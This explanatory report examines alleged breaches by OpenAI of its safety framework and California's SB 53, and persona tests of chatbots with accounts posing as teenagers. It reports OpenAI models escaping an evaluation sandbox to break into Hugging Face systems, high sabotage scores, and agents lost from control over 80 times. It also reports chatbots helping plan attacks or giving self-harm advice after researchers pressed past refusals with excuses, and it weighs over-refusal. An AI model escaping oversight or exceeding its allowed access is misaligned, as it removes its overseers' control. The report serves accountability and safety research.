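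The other evidence was mixed. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But when the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI may therefore have been right that the model lacked the necessary autonomy.

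But OpenAI used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it treated the model as having it. It couldn't properly measure long-range autonomy either, but it treated that ability as absent. If it had been equally cautious about both, the misalignment safeguards would have applied on either reading of the clause.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also warned that GPT-5.3-Codex's higher scores for sabotage ability might weaken safety arguments that depend on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this kind. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, although Apollo found little covert deception.

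### The July breach and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High for cybersecurity, and at least one unreleased model that was more capable. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, several critics told Nolan (2026) that the models appeared to have reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

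A model can reach Critical for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carries it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the incident, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and exploited several previously unknown flaws. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

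Johnston also pointed out the main source of doubt. If "all severity levels" includes the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control over an operating system, the incident may not have demonstrated enough. A single incident is also weak evidence of whether a model could attack "many" critical systems.

These doubts affect only the first route. The critics have a better case on the second, which requires a "novel" strategy and a "hardened" target, but not a range of severities or a large number of systems. OpenAI didn't say how well defended a hardened target must be, but in its description of the risk, it gave attacks that use previously unknown flaws as an example of novel operations. In February, OpenAI had used the description of the risk to interpret the requirement beside it, and the same approach would have helped its critics in July.

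A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to stop work on the model. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it had not specified any in the April 2025 framework. It wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. The promise gave OpenAI an incentive to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold, the same incentive that Anthropic had complained about in its own policy.

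OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving outside advisers and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The breach also revived the February complaint. OpenAI had said that only an autonomous model would need certain safeguards, and its models had now worked independently for days, so Johnston asked where those safeguards were. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a partial answer from August, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

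This shows the danger of making safeguards depend on an uncertain estimate of a model's abilities. If the estimate is too low, the company won't have the safeguards in place when it needs them. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different and weaker model.

### The August rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It cited the Hugging Face breach and its finding that Astra, its next model, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. The company said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

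The most concrete change was that OpenAI made its new monitoring system compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had been using the system since 7 August whenever Astra used tools. The new requirement means OpenAI no longer has to decide whether a model has long-range autonomy before it starts monitoring. This is close to what the Midas Project wanted in February, although the breach is much more likely than the criticism to have prompted the change.

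The rewrite came late by OpenAI's own standards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the change only after it could no longer rule out that Astra had. It had also promised in February, six months before announcing the change, to clarify the disputed clause in a future version. OpenAI did pause some work on Astra, which met at least part of the old text's requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model that month. The April 2025 text allowed further development only if OpenAI had by then specified the missing Critical standards.

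SB 53 lets OpenAI revise its framework, but a revision doesn't undo any earlier breach of the version in force at the time. For future disputes, the framework's exact wording matters more than the announcement. If OpenAI writes the autonomy condition into the requirement, the February argument becomes much easier to settle, though largely in the company's favour.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted stricter rules than those it had opposed a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

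### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. This complaint concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning it a tier from one to three for each risk. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

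OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It replied that it was confident in its compliance with SB 53, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed all these models under the Preparedness Framework and published the results, including Astra's Critical rating.

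That answer works better for some of the four risks than for others. The table compares them with the assessments in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| Risk in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity, with High and Critical thresholds |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Thresholds for biological and chemical risks only; OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks without thresholds |
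| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025 |
| Loss of control | No overall assessment; OpenAI studies some of the relevant abilities, such as long-range autonomy, without thresholds |

OpenAI had already published a detailed assessment and its most serious rating for cyber offence, so readers mostly lacked a label there. They had no overall assessment of loss of control. The Midas Project focused on this omission, which is hard to defend two months after OpenAI had lost control of its models.

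SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework. This duty applies even if, as OpenAI could argue, the company promised to assign tiers but not to publish them. OpenAI may therefore have broken the publication rule if it assigned the tiers and kept them private, and it probably broke its own framework if it never assigned them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly covers a model evading its developer's control, but it doesn't obviously cover manipulation.

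The September allegation is stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier without interpreting an ambiguous clause or estimating a model's autonomy.

### How voluntary the frameworks are

Nolan's July article called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement, whereas the February article had called OpenAI's commitments legally binding. Both are partly right, because OpenAI first published the framework voluntarily, but since January SB 53 has required large developers to have a framework and follow it. Johnston described this requirement as a very low floor, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and keep to it.

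It is harder to determine which document the law requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI didn't publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May, so the Preparedness Framework was presumably the binding one earlier in the year. In February, OpenAI defended its interpretation of that framework and said it complied with SB 53. Nolan didn't report the company arguing that the law didn't apply to the Preparedness Framework.

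Since May, it has been less clear whether OpenAI is legally required to keep the promises in its Preparedness Framework. It is if the Frontier Governance Framework incorporates them. If that document only refers to them as background, OpenAI might be able to ignore its promise to halt at Critical without breaking the part of SB 53 that requires it to follow its framework. Anthropic has separated its documents more explicitly, and Gallagher criticises it for keeping its detailed promises in the one that isn't legally binding.

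For the February allegation, the Preparedness Framework was probably binding, but its meaning was in dispute. For the July allegation, both its meaning and its legal status were uncertain. The September allegation has the clearest legal basis of the three because it concerns the document OpenAI wrote for regulators.

Even a binding framework may not guarantee much. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on an analysis of which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision on a release and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that the framework allowed it to go ahead with weak safeguards. That would be a poor defence against the September allegation, but a more plausible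 one against the February allegation.

### What SB 53 covers inside a company

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law therefore covers a promise about safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", as long as the promise appears in the binding framework.

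The law's threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than OpenAI's. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would be a catastrophe under the law but would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one reason the Preparedness Framework alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

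The duty to report incidents is much narrower. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach, because the law covers incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had nevertheless contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

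KQED's summary omits that the law also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so someone could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but they would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and getting past a technical barrier is not necessarily deception. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to the state, not the public.

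Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but that the work was unfinished. The maximum fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size. If each of the three releases without tiers counted as one violation, the fines would total at most $3 million, or about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites.

Gallagher wants minimum standards for what a framework must contain, independent checks on whether companies follow it, and some barrier to weakening it when it becomes inconvenient. She compares this to financial reporting, where companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors check them against. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good standards. The February dispute suggests that an independent referee would help even without new standards.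 No outside body could decide what the clause meant, or whether the autonomy tests were good enough, before the model went on sale. OpenAI has since let in its first embedded outside assessors.

### The Attorney General's response

Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so the Midas Project can't sue OpenAI over these alleged breaches. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

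The California Attorney General's Office became much more active after the Hugging Face breach. It opened a formal investigation into the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

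California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general.

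Some of California's claims resemble the Midas Project's. The state says OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. But in the introduction to the complaint, the state doesn't identify the policies or mention the disputed clause about internal deployment. It puts more weight on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

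This approach has practical advantages. To show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, California doesn't have to establish which framework was legally binding or whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It is also seeking an injunction that could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas the penalty for breaking a framework under SB 53 is a fine. Bonta had used a different source of leverage before SB 53 took effect. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, October 2025) announced that his office had secured safety concessions from OpenAI during the company's restructuring.

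The state still has to prove the allegations in its complaint. The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, even an official with subpoena power had been unable to get a full account by November, and the Midas Project has to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

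## Tests with accounts posing as teenagers

The Midas Project had no direct evidence of how OpenAI's internal models behaved, but critics can test a public chatbot directly. In a persona test, researchers pose as a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old, and classify the chatbot's replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against hate and disinformation online, has run two tests with accounts posing as teenagers. For *Fake Friend* (August 2025), its researchers asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. For *Killer Apps* (March 2026), CCDH and CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help a boy plan a violent attack. Between these two reports, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, examined mental-health conversations on four chatbots. Its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025)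 concluded that teenagers shouldn't use any of them for emotional support.

### Inventing a teenager

For *Fake Friend*, CCDH invented three 13-year-old Americans: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. For each persona, it registered a free ChatGPT account and wrote 20 prompts. Researchers then posed as each teenager for up to two hours, using a version of ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They accepted the chatbot's suggestions for continuing when these seemed likely to lead to more harmful content. If it refused a request, they tried an excuse, such as saying the question was for a presentation. The conversations therefore show what a persistent teenager could get out of ChatGPT, but are weak evidence of what a typical one gets.

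A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so CCDH also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that software developers use to send requests to a model. This produced 1,200 replies.

*Killer Apps* had a more uniform design. The researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in Virginia and one in Dublin, according to *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026). They wrote 18 scenarios, nine for each country, which included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and the bombing of a synagogue. In each scenario, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, two opening prompts suggested that the boy had violence in mind, and two more asked for practical help, such as finding a location or a weapon. The researchers ran each scenario twice, which gives 72 replies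 to requests for help per chatbot and 720 in all.

Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab, who based the scenarios on patients they had treated. The tests covered 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. In some tests, the supposed teenager stated a problem outright in a single message, while in others the symptoms came out gradually, and often indirectly, over a long conversation. The testers used teen accounts with the available protections switched on, except for Claude, which has no teen version because Anthropic's terms require users to be adults.

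Companies use the same method on one another. Meta's contractors reportedly used fake teen accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*).

### Who judged the replies, and how

In *Fake Friend*, CCDH researchers read all 1,200 replies and labelled a reply harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. They also recorded whether each harmful reply included a warning and whether it suggested a way to continue. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements. This is better than relying on one person, but someone who checks an existing label will probably agree with it more often than someone who labels the reply without seeing it. CCDH doesn't report how often the researchers disagreed. All of them worked for CCDH, which campaigns on the issue.

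CCDH counted a reply with a warning as harmful if the rest of it was dangerous. That seems right for the worst cases. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the activity and then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it anyway, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The label is harder to apply to milder cases, because some of the 60 prompts are close to ordinary health questions that most parents would want a chatbot to answer, including one about food and stress. CCDH seems to have allowed for this, since it found nothing harmful in any of the API replies to 24 of the prompts.

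For *Killer Apps*, CCDH and CNN recorded whether each chatbot reply gave "actionable" help or refused, and separately whether it tried to discourage the user from violence. A chatbot could therefore discourage the user and still answer the question. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 replies (68%) and discouraged violence in about 55 (76%), so at least six replies discouraged violence without refusing.

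A single percentage for "actionable" help gives the same weight to a campus map and to advice on making a bomb more lethal. A map is useful to an attacker, but also to a new pupil, and anyone can find one online.

Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists took their standard, a duty of care, from medicine. They asked whether the person in the conversation could be in danger, and what reasonable steps would help to prevent it. A safe reply had to recognise warning signs, judge how serious they were and direct the user to professional care. They also judged how helpful the reply was, including its accuracy and empathy. Psychiatrists are better qualified than campaigners to recognise a reply that misses early signs of psychosis. However, the researchers reported a risk level rather than a rate, so readers can't calculate how precise the result is or easily compare it with a later test.

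The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a charity that researches extremism, used a more detailed way of classifying replies. It collected about 1,800 replies from ten chatbots in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) classified each reply by type, kind of harm and risk on a scale from one to five, so it could distinguish a chatbot that accepts a conspiracy theory from one that incites violence. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

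### What the chatbots did

Across the ten chatbots in *Killer Apps*, about 75% of replies gave usable help and 12% discouraged the user, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and My AI did so in 54% of its replies.

Claude gave most of the replies that discouraged violence. The ten chatbots did so in 12% of 720 replies, or about 86, and about 55 of these came from Claude. The other nine discouraged violence in only about 31 of 648 replies, or 5%. Even those that sometimes refused rarely tried to talk the boy out of it.

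Character.AI lets users chat with role-playing characters. CCDH counted seven replies in which it encouraged violence, and Hart reports in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* that six of these also offered help with planning. In one of them, a filter cut off the text as it was appearing, but only after the chatbot had suggested shooting an executive.

In *Fake Friend*, CCDH judged 638 of the 1,200 API replies harmful, or 53%. The rate varied by subject:

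| Subject | Harmful replies | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 176 | 400 | 44% |
| Eating disorders | 264 | 400 | 66% |
| Substance abuse | 198 | 400 | 50% |

Nearly half of the harmful replies (297 of 638) also suggested a way to continue the conversation. On the ordinary website, ChatGPT gave two of the three personas harmful advice within two minutes of registration, and it wrote suicide notes for the depressed girl after 72 minutes. CCDH found that registration had no effective age check and did not ask for proof of parental consent.

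Common Sense Media found in November 2025 that the chatbots had become much better at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm. They did worse when a teenager described other symptoms or revealed them gradually. The testers saw chatbots treat signs of a psychiatric emergency as a physical complaint, drift into side issues, and keep giving general advice when they should have urged the teenager to get help. Safeguards also weakened as conversations got longer.

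Dukić and colleagues found a similar weakening of safeguards in quite different conversations. On their five-point scale, the average risk of mainstream chatbots' replies rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. The chatbots were not more careful in more dangerous scenarios, as scores barely changed between the milder ones and those closest to violent action. The similar result from different conversations makes it more likely that the weakening Common Sense Media observed is a general property of chatbots and not a result of how its testers wrote their scripts.

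ISD's study found much less risk than CCDH's, with only about one in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots being high-risk. This is compatible with the 75% in *Killer Apps* because the ISD researchers looked for replies that could contribute to radicalisation, whereas CCDH's testers asked for practical help and counted how often they got it. A chatbot might argue against a conspiracy theory and still tell the same user where to find a politician's office. One chatbot can also greatly affect an average. Arya, from the far-right-friendly platform Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180, and those 162 alone would make up 9% of all replies in the study.

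### How precise the percentages are

A test with 72 replies per chatbot can separate Claude from Perplexity, but it can't rank chatbots with similar results. Suppose that a chatbot gives usable help in 44 of its 72 replies, or 61%. If the replies are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 72) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 72%. Someone who read that this chatbot "helps in most cases" should therefore know that the real figure might be close to half.

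The real margin is probably larger because the replies aren't independent. The two requests in a scenario follow the same opening, and the second run repeats the first. A chatbot that detects the danger in one run will often detect it in the other, so the second run adds less information than a new scenario would. The table shows the margin under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the 72 replies | Equivalent number of independent replies | Margin for a rate of 61% |
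|---|---|---|
| Every reply is independent | 72 | 11 points |
| The two runs always give the same result | 36 | 16 points |
| All four replies in a scenario always give the same result | 18 | 23 points |

The truth is presumably somewhere in between. CCDH could find out by publishing how often the two runs agreed.

Claude refused most often, in 68% of its replies, followed by My AI at 54%. Even if the replies were independent, the margin of error on this 14-point gap would be about 16 points, so Claude's lead in refusals could be chance. Comparing the two scenario by scenario would be more sensitive, since both chatbots got the same prompts. Claude's lead in discouraging violence is much larger and can't plausibly be chance.

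The formula fails for Perplexity, because a rate of exactly 100% gives a margin of zero. In such cases, statisticians use a rule of thumb and estimate the upper limit by dividing three by the number of observations. Three divided by 72 is about 4%, so Perplexity might refuse up to one such request in 25, although it refused none in the test.

*Fake Friend* has many more replies, but they cluster even more strongly by prompt. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful API replies, and 638 of the 720 replies to those 36 prompts (89%) were harmful. ChatGPT was therefore fairly consistent for most prompts, and CCDH learned nearly as much from the first few attempts as from all 20.

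If the 1,200 replies were independent, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 3 points. That is a fair guide to how much the figure would vary if CCDH ran the same 60 prompts again. But readers usually want to know how ChatGPT handles such questions in general, and for that purpose the sample is only 60 questions. The margin then rises to at least 11 points, about the same as for one chatbot in *Killer Apps*. Even this margin assumes a random sample of what vulnerable teenagers ask, but CCDH wrote the prompts to test known dangers, partly by drawing on self-harm forums.

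CCDH's claim that harmful replies are reproducible is well supported by the 89% figure. Its comparison with its 2023 study is weaker. CCDH found that 41% of replies about eating disorders were harmful in 2023 and 66% in 2025, but the increase could come from a change in ChatGPT, in the questions or in what the researchers counted as harmful. Only a test with the same prompts and coding rules could distinguish between these explanations.

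### Why the programming interface differs from the app

The best-known figure in *Fake Friend*, 53%, comes from the API, which teenagers don't use. In the consumer app, OpenAI gives the model hidden instructions on how to behave, the app can remember earlier conversations, and separate filters can flag a message. Developers who use the API get fewer of these additions and supply their own. CCDH tried to match the app by choosing the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT and a middle setting for randomness, but it couldn't copy OpenAI's hidden instructions.

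The API requests also carried no record of the user's age, whereas the accounts in the app had a birth date that made the user 13. Hardly any of the 60 prompts state an age either. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports repeating "each test 20 times", which could give the impression that the conversations with the 13-year-olds were repeated. CCDH repeated only the prompts, so the 53% describes how the model answered an anonymous user.

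Although the app has more safeguards than the API, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply in the app, compared with 36 that did so at least once in 20 attempts through the API. CCDH suggests that OpenAI's hidden instructions may make the app more likely to comply, but the difference in method explains the result at least as well. In the app, the researchers could respond to a refusal with an excuse, and ChatGPT had the earlier conversation as context, so an excuse that had worked once could help get later questions answered. In one case, the app flagged a question as a possible violation of its rules but answered it a few minutes later.

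So the API figure probably underestimates what a determined teenager could have got from the app in the summer of 2025. The study does not show whether the app was safer or more dangerous than the API for a teenager who asks once and gives up.

### Do Claude's refusals prove that safeguards are feasible?

CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, concluded from Claude's results that the risk is "entirely preventable". He argued in The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) that one company had shown that the technology exists and the others lacked the will to use it. The first part of his argument is sound, though limited. If one commercial chatbot can recognise a dangerous pattern over four messages, the task is possible with current technology, and a competitor can't defend itself by claiming otherwise.

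But "entirely" is too strong, since Claude failed to refuse in 23 of 72 replies. The study also can't show how often the chatbots refuse harmless requests, because all 18 scenarios involved violence. A chatbot that refused every question would have got a perfect score. To measure unnecessary refusals, the researchers would have had to ask for the same map or shop after an innocent opening, for example from a boy who is about to change schools, and count how often each chatbot refused.

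Refusals could affect many innocent users because innocent questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that a million conversations include a request of this kind and that 100 of them come from people planning an attack. A chatbot that refuses 68% of the planners and 1% of everyone else will turn away 68 planners and about 10,000 innocent users. That might still be worthwhile, since an innocent user who can't get a map from a chatbot will find it elsewhere within a minute, but many attackers will find it too.

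When the supposed boy in Dublin asked where to buy a knife, Claude referred back to his earlier questions about revenge, stabbings and a particular school, and gave the numbers of crisis services. This suggests that it was responding to the pattern of questions and not just to the word "knife". The reply is some evidence that Claude wrongly refuses fewer requests than a blanket ban would, but a few quoted replies can't establish its rate of false refusals.

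Refusals do more harm in mental-health conversations, where the person asking may need the answer. A study of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini found that some chatbots answered dangerous questions about suicide methods but avoided direct answers to people looking for help. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time but was reluctant to answer a low-risk question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A company that responded to *Fake Friend* by refusing all questions related to suicide could leave more people without the help they ask for.

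The same study also shows that safety and helpfulness don't have to conflict. A chatbot that answers dangerous questions and avoids harmless ones could become both safer and more helpful, so at least some of the failures could have been avoided without making the chatbot less helpful.

Gizmodo calls My AI a "wrapper" for ChatGPT, meaning that Snapchat built it on OpenAI's technology. My AI refused in most of its replies, while ChatGPT helped in most of its own. Snapchat's additional instructions and filters may therefore have made a difference without any change to the underlying model, which is further evidence that better safeguards are feasible. The evidence is weak, because the samples are small and the two products may have used different versions of the model, but adding such instructions and filters would be a cheap improvement for other companies to copy.

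*Killer Apps* questions whether Claude would do as well again, because Anthropic weakened its safety pledge after the tests. The pledge covered pausing development and release, not which requests Claude refuses, so weakening it is a poor reason to expect Claude to give would-be attackers more help. A better reason for doubt is that Anthropic has since released new models, which need their own tests.

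### The companies' answers

OpenAI called *Killer Apps* flawed and misleading. OpenAI and Google both told CNN that they had introduced new models since the tests. Google added that the researchers had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini. In its own review, Google found that the current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and gave no actionable information beyond what is available in a library or on the open web.

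Google's point about the age of the model is fair but limited. The tests took place in November and December 2025 and CCDH published the results in March 2026, but the replies were what Google's users could have received at the time of the tests. Outsiders also can't check Google's internal review. Google could publish the transcripts with the dangerous details removed.

The library comparison is a better objection to the word "actionable" than to the study as a whole. Much of what the chatbots supplied was public, but CCDH was testing whether they detect a pattern of warning signs in a conversation. A librarian who had just heard a boy talk about revenge and past school shootings would be unlikely to help him find a gun shop.

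Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem but didn't say what it had changed. Microsoft reported that new safety features had improved Copilot's replies. Anthropic and Snapchat said they regularly reassess their safeguards. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers that conversations with its characters are fictional. DeepSeek didn't answer CNN's requests for comment.

Character.AI's defence is the weakest of these. A disclaimer may stop a teenager from believing that a character is real, but it doesn't make the character's advice safer. The company had also announced in October 2025, before CCDH's tests began, that it would stop minors having open-ended conversations on its platform. Either the ban hadn't fully taken effect when the researchers posed as 13-year-olds, or it didn't stop them.

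### What the groups want

Ahmed said that chatbots should have met the requests in *Killer Apps* with "an immediate and total refusal". After *Fake Friend*, CCDH asked OpenAI to enforce its own rules against promoting self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse, introduce meaningful age restrictions, and build protections into its products from the start. It also asked lawmakers to require regular reports on harmful prompts and how well safeguards perform, along with risk assessments that independent experts can check.

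Common Sense Media directs much of its advice to families. It says that teenagers shouldn't use chatbots for mental-health advice or emotional support, and that parents should explain why a chatbot that helps with homework isn't as reliable about depression. It also advises parents to watch for signs of dependence, such as distress when a teenager can't reach the chatbot. If a young user raises a mental-health problem, Common Sense Media wants the chatbot to direct them quickly to human help rather than prolong the conversation, and it objects to follow-up questions that keep teenagers talking.

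Dukić and colleagues partly disagree with CCDH about refusals. They want companies to do more than refuse requests and block accounts, because a user who loses access may take the same grievance elsewhere. In their tests, Claude was the only chatbot that consistently calmed conversations down while recognising signs of radicalisation, and they see this approach as a possible model for prevention. They recommend stricter safeguards for companion chatbots, clear routes for referring users to help, tests of long and escalating conversations, and legislation to cover chatbots that fall outside Britain's online safety rules.

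The two positions are compatible when someone asks about a weapon, because a chatbot can refuse to give the information and still try to help the person. They differ more over a lonely teenager who has expressed hateful ideas but hasn't asked for anything dangerous. A refusal would end the conversation, while a good reply might help the teenager more.

### What changed, and why

Meta's unspecified fix is the clearest case of a company changing its product because of one of these studies, since Meta linked the fix to the findings. Microsoft's new features may be another, but the company could have already planned them. The new models from OpenAI and Google are weak evidence of *Killer Apps*' influence, because both companies regularly release new models regardless of criticism.

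ChatGPT's protections for teenagers have changed since *Fake Friend*. CCDH reported in August 2025 that the service had no effective parental controls. By November, Common Sense Media could test ChatGPT on teen accounts with parental controls switched on. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) lists stronger protections around suicide, self-harm, and romantic or sexual conversations.

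These steps match what CCDH had asked for, but the timing alone doesn't show that *Fake Friend* caused them. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) attributes the launch to a wave of teenage suicides and other concerns about young people's use of chatbots. Families have also sued OpenAI over deaths they attribute to ChatGPT. Unlike a critical study, such a lawsuit can force a company to pay damages and disclose internal documents. The study probably helped by showing that the problem was easy to reproduce and not confined to a few tragic cases.

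Character.AI also faced several pressures at once. In September 2025, youth safety experts declared the platform unsafe for teenagers after tests on accounts registered to minors produced hundreds of instances of grooming and sexual exploitation. The company announced its ban on open-ended conversations the following month. It was then also facing lawsuits from parents whose children had died by suicide after long conversations with its chatbots, and it settled several of these lawsuits in January 2026. Persona tests may have influenced the timing of the ban, but *Killer Apps* was published too late to have influenced it.

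OpenAI made its promises on violent users in response to a shooting that took place before *Killer Apps* was published. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over activity linked to violence, but it hadn't told the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The attacker then opened a second account. After the shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who evade bans and give priority to the most dangerous ones, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

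The case also involves how a developer responds after detecting a dangerous user, which persona tests hardly examine. OpenAI's monitoring had detected the attacker, and the failure came afterwards, when the company decided not to alert anyone and didn't stop the second account. CCDH could report only that OpenAI took no action against the three test accounts, which is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats accounts it finds more worrying.

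### The October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens

The most useful follow-up came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's new research arm, which tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teen version. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, again rates the product "Unacceptable Risk". Testing before and after the launch makes it easier to see what the new version changed, which comparing two separate studies can't show reliably.

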